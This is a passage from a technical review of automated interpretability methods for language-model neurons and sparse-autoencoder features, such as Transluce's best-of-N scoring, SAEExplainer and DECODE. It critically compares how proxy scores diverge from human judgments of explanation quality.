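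The contractors seem to have worked only on explanations of neurons, so it is unknown whether people would find the tuned directions nearly five times as clear. Top-and-random sampling is also riskier here than for ordinary neurons, because the search can settle on a direction whose explanation fits its strongest passages perfectly but does not fit most of its weaker ones. The test would rarely detect this.

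### Training on the best-scoring explanations

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, explained all 458,752 neurons in the main processing layers of Llama 3.1 8B for the research organisation Transluce. Their method relies on making many guesses and keeping the best. For one neuron, five guesses by the explainer had these simulation scores:

| Explanation, in brief | Score |
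|---|---|
| Specific delimited terms, often technical | 0.04 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, such as "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Terms from technical or official documents | 0.01 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

The third explanation is also the most useful to a person. In this example, choosing by score removed several vague explanations and kept a precise one.

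To make this affordable, Choi and colleagues trained a small model to predict activations directly. They trained it first on randomly chosen explanations, then used it to find the best explanation of each neuron in a new set. They trained a second version, which became their scorer, on those explanations. For the explainer's training data, they had GPT-4o mini write 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons and used the highest-scoring one for each neuron. The trained explainer then wrote 25 explanations for every neuron, and they again kept the one that scored highest. The whole process cost about $0.046 per neuron.

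The chosen explanations scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for explanations written by people. This comparison favours the method, because the scorer chose each automatic explanation from 25 candidates and had learned from explanations that an earlier version preferred. The score also grew steadily with the number of candidates, following a power law, so more computation can raise the score whether or not readers benefit.

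Choi and colleagues describe their scorer as a proxy for human judgment and call the automatic explanations qualitatively similar to human ones. An impression from comparing explanations side by side can't show that people would predict the neurons any better, let alone 11% better. Puri and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. Among explanations from an explainer trained this way, those with the highest simulation scores had lower purity.

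The choice of test passages may be responsible. Each test had twenty of the most strongly activating passages and five random ones, which Choi and colleagues included to penalise broad explanations. Five are too few to do this reliably, so both the explainer and the scorer were trained on data that barely penalised broad explanations. Transluce has kept this kind of scoring in the trained scorer it also offers for features, which rates explanations by their correlation with the true activations.

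*NeuronScope* (2026) optimises explanations with more attention to breadth. One language model drafts broad explanations of a neuron, and others split them into simple parts and group these by meaning. Another model then rewrites each explanation using the neuron's activations to make it more precise. This avoids describing a neuron with several meanings in one vague sentence.

### Rewarding text that activates the feature

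In June 2026, He, Zhao and colleagues went further in *SAEExplainer* and used activations as a reward for training. Instead of reading passages, their explainer has the feature's direction inserted into its own activations and puts it into words. This works because the explainer is a version of the language model that the SAE was trained on. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that language models explained their own internals better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable, which is a reason to expect good results from this set-up.

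SAEExplainer first learns to imitate the explanations on Neuronpedia. It then writes six explanations for each new feature, and another language model writes four short texts to fit each explanation. An explanation's score is the strongest activation that any of its four texts produces. If the six scores are 40, 36, 20, 5, 0 and 0, the explanation that scored 40 becomes the preferred one. The rejected one is the highest-scoring explanation at least 15% below that, here the one that scored 20, which makes the contrast fairly difficult. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the explainer to make the preferred explanation more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers repeat the whole cycle once.

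This reward has the opposite weakness to simulation scoring. An explanation gets full credit if a single text activates the feature strongly, even if the explanation leaves out most of what activates the feature. Training should therefore encourage narrow explanations that name a strong trigger. One feature's explanation became film titles that include the word "Hates". A language model used this explanation to write a sentence listing three such titles, and the sentence activated the feature about four times as strongly as any text in Neuronpedia's records. He et al. regard this as confirmation that the explanation is right. The result shows that the explanation names a real trigger, but a text packed with triggers reveals little about when the feature activates in ordinary writing.

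Three automated measures improved by different amounts. Generative accuracy, the measure most like the reward, rose by 26 percentage points in the first round of DPO on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It is the share of ten new sentences, written from the explanation, that activate the feature to at least half of its recorded maximum. The share of explanations passing Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test rose by 20 points, and the share passing their output test rose by 5.

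He and colleagues also found that increasing the number of candidates per feature from two to ten on a layer of Gemma 2 9B steadily raised generative accuracy but lowered the output score. They conclude that optimising only for strong activations sacrifices the feature's broader meaning, and they chose six candidates as a compromise.

Unlike the other optimised methods here, SAEExplainer was tested with people. Three annotators each read explanations of 50 features. For each feature, they saw one text that activates it strongly and a similar text that doesn't activate it at all, and chose the one they expected to activate it. Guessing would give 25 correct answers on average. The table compares their results with generative accuracy on one layer of Llama.

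| Source of the explanation | Correct answers out of 50 | Generative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default | 31.0 | 33.9% |
| Activation Oracles | 31.7 | 31.2% |
| GPT | 37.3 | 54.5% |
| Claude | 40.7 | 55.7% |
| SAEExplainer | 43.7 | 58.4% |

Activation Oracles is an earlier method that trains a model to answer questions about activations. The order is nearly the same in both columns, so human judgment rose with the score. The lead over Neuronpedia's default explanations is too large to be chance, but the lead over Claude's is only three answers out of 50, which could easily be chance.

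The annotators did not see any explanations that SAEExplainer wrote before its preference training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward and how much from giving the explainer the feature's direction. The test also used only strong activations, so an explanation that described only the strongest trigger could still do well. The explanations helped people recognise strong examples, which is close to what the reward encourages.

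### Checks that could catch the problem

Van der Ben and colleagues suggest checking that scores are stable before using them to compare SAEs. The researcher repeats the scoring with several random draws, then calculates the ICC and the overlap of the top features. An ICC below 0.5 or a lift below 2 is a warning. None of the four scores reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws on either of their models. Five draws for about 240 Pythia features took only roughly 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours.

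They also propose a reporting checklist covering the corpus, the number of activating passages and how the researchers selected them, the number of draws, the explainer's version, and at least one measure of stability. The list omits the scorer, probably because they never varied it in their experiments. Paulo and colleagues' results suggest it should be included, since a smaller scorer gave the same explanations lower scores.

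Neither proposal would stop a flaw from inflating scores, since a flawed test can be repeatable. Using several scores can help if their flaws differ. An explainer trained on simulation scores should be tested for precision on difficult passages where the feature is inactive. One trained to produce strong activations, like SAEExplainer, should be tested for recall over the feature's whole activation range. In both cases, the score used for training is the least informative one to report afterwards, and baselines that ignore the explanation are still necessary.

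### Bringing people back in

*DECODE*, published in November 2026, describes a tool that extends a few human judgments to a whole dictionary of features. For each feature, an expert sees passages from every quarter of the activation range, explanations by three language models, and three scores for each explanation. The expert labels some features as well explained, as having a pattern in the words' form or context that the explanations miss, or as noisy, with no coherent pattern. A classifier trained on these labels then labels the remaining features.

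The tool also shows pairs of features with similar directions, which can reveal problems that scoring each feature separately would miss. One feature in the study activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", while another activated only on "state". Both explanations were accurate, but splitting the words between two features served no clear purpose.

Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours diagnosing an SAE with 16,384 features. To check the results, one of the tool's developers labelled 233 of the features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. These reference labels reflect one person's understanding of the categories, so they aren't an objective standard. The study compares labels by macro-F1, which averages F1 over the five categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

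| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Fixed cut-offs on automatic measures | 0.36 |
| One expert, with the classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

Someone who trusted the scores would have accepted most of the noisy features, which have no coherent pattern, because the fixed cut-offs classified 58% of them as well explained and correctly identified only 10%. Single experts, helped by the classifier, correctly identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features. They were also stricter about what counted as well explained, and recognised 55% to 75% of the well-explained features, compared with 84% for the cut-offs.

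The result for three experts is weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary, because every feature in the reference set had a label from at least one of them. The experts' labels had a macro-F1 of 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's had only 0.23 to 0.29, worse than the simple cut-offs. The tool is designed to direct experts to ambiguous features, so the classifier may do better on ordinary ones. Until someone checks a random sample, there is no more reason to trust its labels for about 16,000 features than to trust an automated score.

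Two of the three experts largely ignored the scores, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgment because of them. The explanations had more influence. One expert read the interpretation that the language models agreed on before looking at the passages, and later had to reverse three labels. The two who studied the passages first did not have this problem, and *DECODE* recommends that future tools make everyone work in that order.
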